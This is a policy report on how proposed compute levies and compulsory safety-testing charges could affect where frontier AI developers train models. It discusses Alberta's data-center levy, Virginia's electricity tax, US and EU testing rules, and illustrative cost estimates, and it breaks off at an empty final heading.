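# How compute levies and mandatory safety-testing charges affect where frontier AI is developed

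## The charges, the developers and the four meanings of location

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every such model starts with a training run, which can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Proposed charges on developers come in two kinds. A per-run compute levy is a sum that a developer owes for each training run above a set size. A testing charge is what a developer must pay for compulsory safety tests or audits, whether to a public body or to a private auditor. Either one makes frontier development more expensive in the place that imposes it, and critics say that developers would go elsewhere as a result.

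Suppose a government charges a developer for a large training run at a data center on its territory. The developer pays, releases the model and starts planning a bigger run. It can use the same data center and pay again, rent chips in another country, postpone the run, or shrink it enough to avoid the charge. If it goes abroad, it may move only the computing work, or it may move its staff and registered office as well.

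No government appears to collect a levy on each training run, and no published study appears to measure how one would affect location. None of the 34 headings in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) is a charge per training run. The nearest are taxes on data-center electricity, computer equipment and cloud computing. The evidence on location is therefore indirect, and comes from cost calculations, economic models, the history of other mobile industries and what AI developers have done so far.

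### Training runs, compute and thresholds

During training, a computer feeds data to a model and adjusts the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determines its output. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled.

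Training compute is the number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate this for one Nvidia A100, an older chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 530,000 such chips for one week, or 53,000 for ten weeks, and somewhat more in practice because chips rarely work at full speed.

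Rules for large models usually apply above a threshold of training compute. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, used 10^26. Heim and Koessler favour thresholds as a first filter because developers can estimate compute before training starts and small companies fall below them. But computing capacity has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas, in autumn 2026, at the equivalent of about 1.02 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so at peak speed the site would pass 10^26 FLOP in a little over a day. A levy with that threshold would cover many more training runs now than it would have in 2023.

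Thresholds also give developers a way to avoid a charge without relocating. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, call size cutoffs brittle and expect companies to restructure around them. There is also no agreed way to measure the size of a training run. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, in which the model learns from a broad dataset, while the EU also counts later refinement and the production of synthetic data. If a levy covered only pre-training, a developer could shift work to later stages. Tax revenue would then fall much as if the developer had left, even though the work had stayed in the country.

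### The forms a charge can take

In public debate, people use "compute tax" and "FLOP tax" loosely. In the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a compute tax is a levy on the computing power used to train models. Other writers include the computing power used to run them afterwards. It helps to separate seven forms when studying their effect on location.

| Form | What sets the amount | Who pays first | How to pay less without leaving |
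|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge per run | Number of runs above the threshold | Developer | Do fewer, larger runs |
| Charge per FLOP | Operations in the run | Developer | Train more efficiently |
| Percentage of compute cost | Price of chip time | Developer or cloud provider | Own the chips, so that no invoice exists |
| Levy on hardware or electricity | Chips bought or power used | Data-center owner or operator | Use more efficient equipment |
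| Fee per test | Number of tests | Developer | Release fewer models |
| Annual assessment | A share of the regulator's budget | Every covered developer | Reduce whatever measure sets the share |
| Compulsory private audit | The auditor's price | Developer | Find a cheaper auditor |

A flat charge adds the least per operation to the largest runs. A charge per FLOP rises with the size of the run, but it falls when a developer finds a way to do the same work with fewer operations. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI output, objects that if a finished model needs half as many operations to produce the same answer, the tax halves while the economic value stays the same. Faivre and Cen point out that large companies could avoid a percentage tax on purchases of compute by building their own data centers, and that a tax on that internal use would only make sense per unit.

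A percentage charge can also apply to income. The Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won’t make Australia an AI nation* proposes a charge of 2.5% on the revenues of AI providers, large cloud companies and data-center operators. Whether a charge is based on revenue, profit or compute matters for unprofitable developers. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. They would still owe a per-run levy.

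Testing brings costs beyond the tester's bill. Staff must prepare for the tests, and if the law holds back a release until they are finished, the developer loses profit in the meantime, which is the delay cost. A developer comparing two countries would look at the net burden in each:

net burden = levy + testing charge + internal compliance cost + delay cost − value of what the developer gets in return

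The last term could be a certificate that customers trust or government help with security. A country with a high levy and quick, useful testing might impose a smaller net burden than one with no levy and slow approval.

### Why governments would charge, and the warning about leakage

Faivre and Cen of Carnegie Mellon University give three purposes for taxing AI. The first is correction, because a price on a harmful activity leads companies to do less of it or find a substitute. The second is redistribution from those who profit from AI to those who bear its costs, such as residents near data centers who face higher electricity bills. The third is to fund oversight, since regulators need money for monitoring, audits and technical staff. They cite the fees US tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation as a precedent.

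They also warn of leakage, the movement of a charged activity to a place where it is not charged. They write that taxes on data centers create incentives to move computation to another state or country, and that companies could also shift model training, ownership of intellectual property or reported profits. They expect coordination between governments to reduce the problem. They add that a company that stays may still cut its research spending because its costs are higher, so a charge could do harm even if no company left. They base all of this on general tax theory and do not estimate how much activity would move.

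How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of the charge. If the purpose is to relieve a strained local power grid, the charge works for residents even when a data center moves elsewhere, because the strain moves with it. A charge meant to redistribute money works less well when developers relocate, because the revenue is lost. Relocation does nothing to reduce catastrophic risk, such as the use of a model to help make a biological weapon. The same model still exists, people in the charging country may still be exposed to it, and the regulator can no longer collect its fee or observe the training.

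In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ostertag (2026) makes the firmer claim that a compute tax would "drive investment abroad". That phrase could describe several events with very different consequences for the country imposing the tax.

### Four things that can move

A developer's legal seat is the place where it is registered. This category also includes intellectual property, whose location depends on which company in the group owns the code, patents and model weights (the trained parameters). A developer can change its registration and transfer its intellectual property within the group without moving any engineers, although tax and security law may restrict this.

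Researchers are harder to shift. They have homes and families, and rival employers nearby would be glad to hire those who refuse to go.

Training clusters are large groups of linked chips used for training runs. A finished data center is impractical to move, so developers choose where to do their next run or build their next site.

The fourth is the market served, meaning the people and companies that use the model. A developer cannot take its customers along when it moves, so it leaves a market only if it stops serving them.

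OpenAI could move one of these while the others stay. The company has its head office in San Francisco and sells to Americans among many others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centers, lists it as the user of Stargate UAE, a site owned by the Emirati company G42. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the site would have the capacity of about 250,000 H100 chips by December. If the United States charged for every large run on American soil, OpenAI could do the computing for its next run there instead. Engineers in San Francisco would start and supervise the job over a network, the company would remain American, and American customers would use the finished model. But the run would take longer than at Abilene, since the Emirati site would have about a quarter of the capacity, and avoiding a small levy might not be worth the delay.

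A charge on every company registered in the United States would have the opposite effect. OpenAI could in principle avoid it by moving its registered office abroad, while the chips in Texas kept running.

### Place-based and market-based charges

A place-based charge applies when training happens, or the developer is established, in the charging territory. A market-based charge applies when someone sells or uses the model there, wherever the developer trained it. Taxes on data-center electricity are place-based, and taxes on the sale of tokens (the small units of text that AI companies bill for) are market-based. Testing charges can be either, because a government may require a test before training starts in its territory or before a model goes on sale to its residents.

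A developer cannot avoid a true market-based charge by moving its cluster, staff or legal seat. Faivre and Cen therefore describe consumption as "less easily relocated". But they note that a tax on tokens falls mainly on use, not on the earlier training, which is the activity a per-run levy is meant to price. A legislature could combine the two by charging a levy when a model first goes on sale and basing it on the compute used in training, wherever that took place. The levy would still not cover a model that the developer keeps for internal use, and it would depend on foreign records when the training took place abroad.

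A training run may not have a single location. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, observes that developers prefer to concentrate their chips in large clusters, but that newer methods make it more feasible to spread one run over many sites. Rahman is concerned that developers could hide their hardware from regulators. The same methods would also complicate a levy based on location, since a run could be split among several countries and the law would have to specify which part each could charge.

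### The developers and their sites

Five developers stand out for the data centers they use, and all are American or have an American parent company. The table adds Alibaba as the largest Chinese developer in Epoch AI's list. The sites in the table come from the same list.

| Developer | Head office | Main large sites | Owner of the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Stargate Abilene, Texas; Fairwater Atlanta; Fairwater Wisconsin | Oracle; Microsoft |
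| Anthropic | San Francisco | New Carlisle, Indiana; Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, Tennessee | Amazon; SpaceXAI |
| Google DeepMind | London (parent in Mountain View, California) | Pryor, Oklahoma; New Albany, Ohio | Google |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Parent SpaceX in Starbase, Texas | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Zhangbei, Hebei | Alibaba |

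*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists New Carlisle (about 1,037 megawatts), Colossus 2 (946) and Abilene (824) as the three largest operating sites in November. All three are in the United States, as are the five largest planned sites, due in 2027 and 2028. If the US introduced a charge now, developers would therefore already be committed to American buildings for the next couple of years. The figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and a site may serve many jobs and several customers at once. They indicate where the largest runs could happen but don't prove where they did.

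Capacity abroad is smaller but substantial. Epoch AI's June table lists one site in Johor, Malaysia, with the equivalent of about 280,000 H100 chips, and includes others in Indonesia and Portugal. China's position is weaker. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work in data centers owned by other companies, which affects who is charged. A levy on electricity at Colossus 1 would fall first on the site's owner, SpaceXAI, which would presumably try to pass it on to its customer, Anthropic. A per-run levy would fall directly on Anthropic. A tenant may also find it easier to leave than an owner, once its contract allows.

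### Why it matters that there are so few

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the small number of frontier developers as an advantage, because the burden of regulation stays narrow when only a few companies can do frontier runs, and "only once or twice a year". At that rate, five developers would give a tax authority five to ten runs a year to charge. The authority would know every payer and could negotiate with each.

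However, the revenue would be vulnerable to developers leaving. If five developers paid equal shares and one left, revenue would fall by a fifth. Under an annual assessment that funds a fixed regulatory budget, the other four would each have to pay 25% more, which would give them a stronger reason to leave too. Shares are unlikely to be equal in practice. If the largest developer accounted for 40% of the charged compute and left, the others' bills would rise by two thirds.

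The loss of oversight is not proportional to the number of developers lost. A regulator that loses one developer in five may lose the one with the most capable model, and training that model abroad does not reduce its risks. Unless the law also attaches duties to sale or use, the regulator would have no power to inspect the training run, even though people in its own country could be using the model.

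## Charges and testing duties in current laws and bills

None of the laws and bills described here is strictly a per-run compute levy. The computing charges that governments have enacted apply to chips or electricity, regardless of what the chips are used for. The testing rules require or invite developers to evaluate a model or let others evaluate it, and the burden on a developer is mostly its own staff time and any delay to the release.

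The table lists the closest measures, with the binding ones first, then the voluntary one, then two bills before the US Congress.

| Measure | Status | Who bears the cost | Trigger | Amount | Would moving avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta data center levy | Binding from the 2026 calendar year | Whoever possesses the computing equipment | Equipment at sites of 75 megawatts (MW) or more that use grid power | Up to 2% a year on a fraction of the equipment's cost | Putting the chips elsewhere would; moving the head office would not |
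| Virginia electricity tax | Binding, 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028 | Holder of the utility account, or whoever supplies the site's own power | Electricity used in a data center | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | Moving the run would; moving the head office would not |
| EU AI Act | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developer | Offering one of the most capable models in the EU | Cost of the developer's own tests | No |
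| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Voluntary, June 2026 | Developer | Agreeing to share a model before release | Staff time | Nothing to avoid |
| S.5054 (US) | Proposed | Owner of the equipment | New AI data center without a green-building certificate | Loss of an early tax deduction | No, because equipment abroad does not get the deduction either |
| S.5061 (US) | Proposed | Developer | Releasing a covered model | 21 days' government access; fine of at least $100,000 a day for refusal | No, unless the developer gives up the US market |

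### How Alberta's levy works

Alberta, a Canadian province with plentiful natural gas, has been trying to attract data centers since 2024. North American governments usually raise money from such sites through sales taxes and property taxes on machinery, but Alberta has neither, so in the summer of 2025 it asked companies about a new charge. The Government of Alberta's *Data centre levy engagement* (2025) lists the options as a levy on the value of computing equipment and a levy on electricity, with a discount for operators that donated computing time to local organizations. The province chose the equipment levy, which the legislature passed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026.

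The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) sets the annual payment as a base multiplied by a rate. The base is 45% of the cost of equipment for its first three year-ends and 15% after that. The rate depends on where the electricity comes from:

rate = 2% × (G − N)/T + 1% × N/T

T is all the electricity the site receives in a year, and G is the part that arrives over the public grid. N is the part of G that comes from new generating capacity the operator has built or contracted for.

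Mondaq's *Powering The Cloud* gives the example of a $10,000 server that runs entirely on ordinary grid power. The operator owes $90 a year for three years and $30 a year after that, so the 2% headline rate amounts to 0.9% of the purchase price a year at first and 0.3% later. If the site instead made half its electricity in its own gas plant, without using the grid, the rate would be 1% and the first payment $45. If that half came over the grid from a new plant, the rate would be 1.5% and the first payment $67.50. A site that made all its own power would owe nothing.

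During the autumn 2025 session, members worried that a company could claim the zero rate for a site's own power by promising to stay off the grid, and then draw power from it anyway. They changed the bill so that on-site power counted at 1% unless the site had no grid connection. Most large sites want a connection as a backup, so few would have qualified for the zero rate. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026) reversed that change, effective 1 January 2026. According to the Western Standard's *Government of Alberta proposes legislation to apply actions from Budget 2026*, the technology minister, Nate Glubish, argued that electricity rules had already closed the loophole. An operator can now avoid the levy without leaving Alberta by building its own power plant. The Rural Municipalities of Alberta, an association of local councils, warned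 that communities expecting new grid-connected generation might not get it.

The other obvious ways to pay less are harder. Splitting a large site into small ones does not help, because the law adds together the capacity of related sites. Buying used chips does not help either, because the law adjusts their price up towards the original cost. A tenant with 10 MW of equipment in a 100 MW building still pays, even though its share is far below the threshold.

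The law charges the "operator", meaning whoever lawfully possesses the equipment. If an AI developer rents chip time, its cloud company pays the levy first. Buying the chips instead would not avoid the levy, which applies to both owned and leased equipment.

The province first counts equipment for the levy on 31 December 2026, though some descriptions wrongly give that as the due date. The return and payment for 2026 are due by the end of February 2028, fourteen months after the year closes. An operator can also agree with the minister on a different schedule of up to 25 years, as long as the total is at least what the formula would give.

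Operators can set the levy against provincial corporate income tax and carry unused credit forward for seven years. Once a data center is profitable enough, the levy adds nothing to its provincial tax. But according to Mondaq, fast write-offs for equipment can keep operators in a tax loss for years, and the province gives no refund, so the credit may expire unused.

Apart from the power-plant route, an operator can reduce the levy only by putting fewer chips in Alberta. The levy is the same whether those chips train a frontier model, stream video or sit idle, so it could influence where a company builds its next site but gives an operator no reason to send a particular training run abroad.

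### How investors responded in Alberta

The province announced the levy in late August 2025, and the first reactions were cool. In *Data centre firms want clarity on Alberta's 'surprise' AI infrastructure levy*, Hemmadi (2025) reported that Todd Coleman, head of the data-center company eStruxture, expected it to make people "press 'pause' for a little bit". eStruxture rents space to customers who would owe the levy on their own hardware. Amazon's cloud business, which had committed to invest $4 billion in Alberta by 2037, wanted more details. The power producer Capital Power worried about whether the province could get the industry started. But eStruxture had begun building a 90 MW site in Calgary and did not change its plans.

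Ten months later, Meta announced its first Canadian data center, a project of more than C$13 billion in Sturgeon County, near Edmonton. By then the levy had been law for seven months. *Meta makes historic investment in Alberta* (BOE Report, 2026), the provincial news release, lists the levy on large grid-connected sites among the project's contributions to the province. The Government of Alberta's *AI Data Centres in Alberta* now says that the site is under construction and that the province paid no subsidy.

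Meta's decision shows that a levy of this size does not rule out a very large investment. But it is weak evidence about how many other companies the levy deterred, and there are several reasons to interpret it cautiously.

Meta may pay much less than the headline rate. The levy falls as the share of new or on-site power rises, and the project combines grid electricity with new gas generation. The main gas plant should open in 2030. Capital Power will supply 250 MW until then, according to the Western Standard's *Capital Power CEO says Alberta's AI strategy is drawing interest*. Meta is also highly profitable, so it can use the tax credit more easily than a loss-making AI company.

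Another difficulty is that Alberta's levy partly replaces taxes that other places already have. The operator of the $10,000 server in Mondaq's example would pay $330 in levy over five years, or 3.3% of the price. Virginia's sales tax on the same server would be 5.3% at purchase, although large data centers there are usually exempt. A company comparing the two would look at the whole tax bill, and Alberta could still be cheaper even with the levy.

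Grid access probably matters more than either point. In June 2025 the provincial grid operator limited new large connections to 1,200 MW until the end of 2028. Companies had by then requested more than 16,000 MW, according to Mondaq. The total passed 20,000 MW in September 2025, and Bennett Jones' *Data Centre West 2026* (2026) put it at over 20,600 MW a year later. Such requests are often speculative, and a company can file them in several places at once. Even so, they exceed the limit by so much that a levy could drive away most of the applicants and the province would still fill all 1,200 MW.

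The best-documented setback for a project was over its location, not the levy. In August 2026 the Alberta Utilities Commission rejected a 1.4-gigawatt power plant for a data center near the town of Olds because the developer had not justified putting it about 800 metres from some 700 homes. In October the commission approved a 920-megawatt plant for another data center in Sturgeon County, according to the Western Standard's *Sturgeon County official says residents ignored public notices*. The telecom company BCE has decided to quadruple a planned data center in neighbouring Saskatchewan to 1.2 gigawatts. The Western Standard does not connect that decision to Alberta's levy, although it could look like leakage.

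Companies have become friendlier in public. At a Calgary conference in September 2026, Meta's head of public policy in Canada praised Alberta's regulatory environment, and an Amazon executive stressed the value of stable policy. Capital Power's chief executive expected other large American companies to follow Meta. All three companies have business with the province or hope for more, so their comments are weaker evidence than the construction.

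Alberta's Bill 42, introduced on 18 November 2026, would require the utilities commission to approve large data centers and would keep most of them at least 600 metres from homes. Blakes' *Alberta Introduces Bill 42* (2026) notes that the commission would not consider what computing the site does. Alberta would thus have a tax on chips and a permit for large data centers, but it would not learn from either who was training which models.

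### Virginia's tax and two proposals on compute

Virginia comes closer to charging for use. Its tax on data-center electricity is the first statewide one in the US, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). The tax adds 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a training run does add to the bill. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips would use roughly 100 million kilowatt-hours if the chips worked at 40% of peak speed and each needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The tax would be about $1 million.

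In Virginia, whoever is responsible for self-supplied electricity owes the state's electricity consumption tax on it, according to the National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Bringing its own power therefore does not help an operator there as it does in Alberta. The tax covers data centers with as little as 1 MW of power and cooling capacity, and it applies to tenants as well as owners if they hold the utility account. A developer could avoid the tax by training in another state.

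The state will keep at most $600 million a year and refund any excess in proportion to what each operator paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, operators would reach that limit by using about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of 6.2 gigawatts. Legislators expect to reach the limit, since they project $1.2 billion over two years. If one operator left after that, the state's revenue would not fall, but the remaining operators would get smaller refunds.

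The same budget keeps the sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment, which the Senate had wanted to end. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) puts the exemption's cost to the state at about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times what the new tax can raise. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that the tax and the new rules could make Virginia less attractive for investment. It is too early to tell whether they will, because the state only began collecting the tax in September 2026. Virginia will also be a poor test of how such a tax affects the location of frontier training, because none of the developers' main large sites described earlier is there.

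Manitoba's government has introduced a bill that would allow higher electricity prices and special levies for large data centers and cryptocurrency operations, according to NetNewsLedger's *Alberta Moves to Restrict AI Data Centres* (2026).

The nearest US federal proposal, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054), would withdraw a tax break. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced it in July 2026. Bonus depreciation lets US companies deduct much of the cost of new equipment in the year they start using it, so they save tax sooner. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the bill would generally deny this deduction to AI data centers without a high-level green-building certificate or an equivalent. A site would count as an AI data center if it had at least one graphics processor and used at least 20% of its space or capacity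 for AI, but the bill includes no method for measuring the 20%.

Losing bonus depreciation under the bill would give developers little reason to go abroad, because federal tax law already denies it to equipment used mainly outside the United States. A developer could keep the deduction by putting up a greener building in the United States. The bill would also require data centers of 25 MW or more to report their electricity and water use, with penalties of up to $100,000 a day for knowingly false reports.

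### Testing before release

The US government currently relies on voluntary testing. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, lets developers submit covered models for a cybersecurity review up to 30 days before release. A developer that dislikes the terms can decline, so it doesn't need to move to avoid them.

Warner's Secure AI Act, S.5061, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) its model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. The agency would test the model and share guidance, but it could not block the release or order changes. According to King & Spalding, the release would not depend on the agency finishing its tests.

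After a warning and seven days to comply, a developer that still refused access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the agency's guidance, or at least $36.5 million over a year. The law firm's account mentions no fee for taking the test. The likely burdens of compliance are therefore preparation, the risk of handing over valuable weights, and up to three weeks of delay. A developer that already gives the government 30 days under the executive order would face no further delay.

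The duty is market-based. It would apply on release, so a developer could not avoid it by relocating. The bill sets no compute threshold and instead covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. A federal board would update the tests of this performance. A developer could not avoid coverage merely by training more efficiently, but it could keep a model for its own use, because the access duty starts only when a model enters commerce.

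Neither of Warner's bills is close to becoming law. In July, King & Spalding thought them unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The firm also describes a proposal from leading AI companies for a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA charges its members fees, so an AI version would probably charge developers an annual fee, even if Congress never passed a testing law.

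The EU has the main binding testing duty. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk, and it requires the provider to evaluate such a model at its own expense, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Article 92, which grants this power, has no provision for billing the developer. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules for these models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties are also market-based, because they apply to any company that places a model on the EU market.

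American states are also adding duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives an office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversight of large developers. If that office bills developers for its budget, it will charge an annual assessment that does not depend on how many training runs each developer does. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. A developer with one flagship model might pay its auditor about the same whether it trained once or five times that year.

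Two California bills on AI audits would not have imposed a testing charge on developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let developers voluntarily seek certification from state-approved private bodies in return for a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, but did not itself require any developer to hire one.

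## What the charges would add to a developer's costs

No government has set a rate for a per-run levy, so any estimate of the bill must use invented numbers. In this example, a developer does four training runs a year, each using 5 × 10^26 FLOP and costing $500 million in compute, or $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The levy is 10 cents per 10^18 FLOP, and the testing charge is a flat $5 million.

| Step | Assumption | Amount |
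|---|---|---|
| Compute for one run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP at $1 per 10^18 | $500 million |
| Levy on one run | 10 cents per 10^18 FLOP | $50 million |
| Testing charge on one run | Flat fee | $5 million |
| Charges on one run | Levy plus testing charge | $55 million |
| Charges in a year | Four runs of the same size | $220 million |

### How realistic the assumptions are

The run is close in size and price to a real case. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which SpaceXAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI separately estimates the cost at $490 million, based on 246 million hours of H100 time at a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. A second method, which uses the purchase price of the chips and the cost of power, gives the same total. Both methods depend on the company's often vague public statements about the size of the run.

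Epoch AI converts FLOP into dollars as follows:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. The H100's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the figures for Grok 4 imply utilisation of about 57%. At 40%, as in the Virginia example earlier, the same run would take 351 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million. The levy would still be $50 million, but its share of the compute bill would fall from 10% to 7%. If cheaper chips cut the price of compute to 50 cents per 10^18 FLOP, the levy would rise to 20% of the bill, and a legislature would have to cut the rate to keep the share at 10%.

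The training costs of the closed models released in 2026 are not public, and estimates for earlier ones are rough. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From that, Epoch AI infers between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the levy could be between $1.1 million and $10 million. Future runs may be far larger. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that single runs could cost up to $10 billion within two years. The levy on a run of that size would be $1 billion at the same rates, though no known run has come near it.

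The $500 million also leaves out salaries. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, from 2024, put research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing a model. If that share still holds, the full cost of the illustrative model would be $700 million to $980 million, and the charges would add 6% to 8% to it.

A developer probably does fewer than four runs a year at this size. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and the first came out in February 2025. That is about 16 a year worldwide, or roughly three for each of five developers, and most are probably smaller than Grok 4. But the number is rising, so a levy with a fixed threshold would apply to more runs each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

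A bigger uncertainty is whether experiments count as training runs. According to Epoch AI, final training runs accounted for about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. A 10% levy would have cost OpenAI about $50 million that year if it covered only the final runs, and about $500 million if it covered the experiments too.

### The bill next to revenue, data centers and electricity

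Anthropic is the easiest developer to compare with because it disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed a *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At that pace, $220 million in charges would be about 0.3% of a year's revenue. But Anthropic has grown very quickly, and the same charges would have been almost 5% of its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

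The charges are larger relative to profit. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. A quarter's share of the charges would be $55 million, or more than 5% of that profit. The charges would be a much larger share of revenue for a developer that trained models of the same size but earned a fraction of Anthropic's revenue.

The charges are also small compared with spending on compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. The charges would add about 0.6% to that. The same page estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Five years of charges would come to $1.1 billion, about 3% of the up-front cost.

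Developers already choose sites partly for cheap electricity, so power prices are a useful comparison. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 million kilowatt-hours. A difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour between two sites would therefore change the cost of a similar run by $3.1 million. The $50 million levy is equivalent to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would have added only $3.4 million to the run.

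However, a developer chooses a site for everything it will do there over several years, and final training runs may be a small part of that. A one-gigawatt site at full load uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a price difference of 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour changes its annual power bill by about $220 million, as much as the charges on all four runs. A developer that moved its training abroad to avoid the charges could lose the entire saving to a slightly worse power contract, even before counting the cost of moving.

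### What a delay costs

A compulsory test can cost a developer far more than the tester's fee if it delays a release. Suppose a new model would add $5 billion a year to the developer's profit. Each day of delay would then cost $13.7 million. A delay lasting the full 21 days of government access in Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would cost about $288 million, five times the combined levy and testing charge on the run. A delay of just over four days would cost as much as the levy and charge together.

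A strong new model could plausibly earn Anthropic another $5 billion, but a minor update would not, so it would be wrong to multiply $288 million by four releases a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company keeps about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that rate, earning another $5 billion would require about $7.6 billion in extra annual sales, an 11% increase over its third-quarter pace.

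Anthropic's filing also describes customer demand that exceeds its compute. A developer in that position would keep its chips busy with the old model during the delay, so it would lose only the extra profit it could have made by running the new model on them.

A compulsory test does not delay a release if it finishes by the time the developer is ready to launch. After training, developers fine-tune a model, run their own safety tests and prepare the product. If this takes 30 days and the government gets the model by day nine, a 21-day test finishes on time. The cost of delay depends only on the days the test adds to the developer's own schedule. This overlap is possible only if the developer is willing to hand over a model it may still change and the tester is willing to accept one.

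A delay may also postpone profit rather than eliminate it. If customers buy three weeks later and the model stays on sale three weeks longer, the developer still earns its $5 billion. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting 21 days for that money costs about $29 million, a tenth of the earlier figure. But if the next model arrives on its original date, the delayed one is on sale for three weeks less and the developer loses the full $288 million. The loss could be greater if customers sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime, though that is less likely when the rival has to wait for the same test.

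Testing can also save a developer money. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if it discovered new capabilities after release. If an outside test had a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure) of preventing a $500 million retraining, it would save the developer $50 million on average, which could cover the test's fee.

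### Estimates of compliance cost

When the European Commission first proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission paid outside consultants for the underlying study, which listed the tasks the law would require and multiplied the hours they would take by wages. The Center for Data Innovation used the consultants' work to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The center belongs to the same think tank that published Ostertag's article, and technology companies are among the think tank's funders.

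Neither figure is much use for estimating compliance costs for frontier models. In the AI Act, "high-risk" refers to uses such as screening job applicants, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models after 2021. A model that costs 3,000 times as much to build does not need 3,000 times as much paperwork, so applying the same percentages to it would overstate the cost.

American state laws offer no record of actual bills yet, because New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit rules do not yet apply.

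The $5 million testing charge can be broken down into staff and computing. Twenty specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $3.3 million over four months. The remaining $1.7 million would rent about 830,000 hours of H100 time. If thorough testing cost ten times as much, the annual charges in the example would rise from $220 million to $400 million. Fifty extra in-house compliance staff at the same pay would add $25 million a year. The developer might also spend money protecting its weights while outsiders had access to them.

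### Paying less without moving

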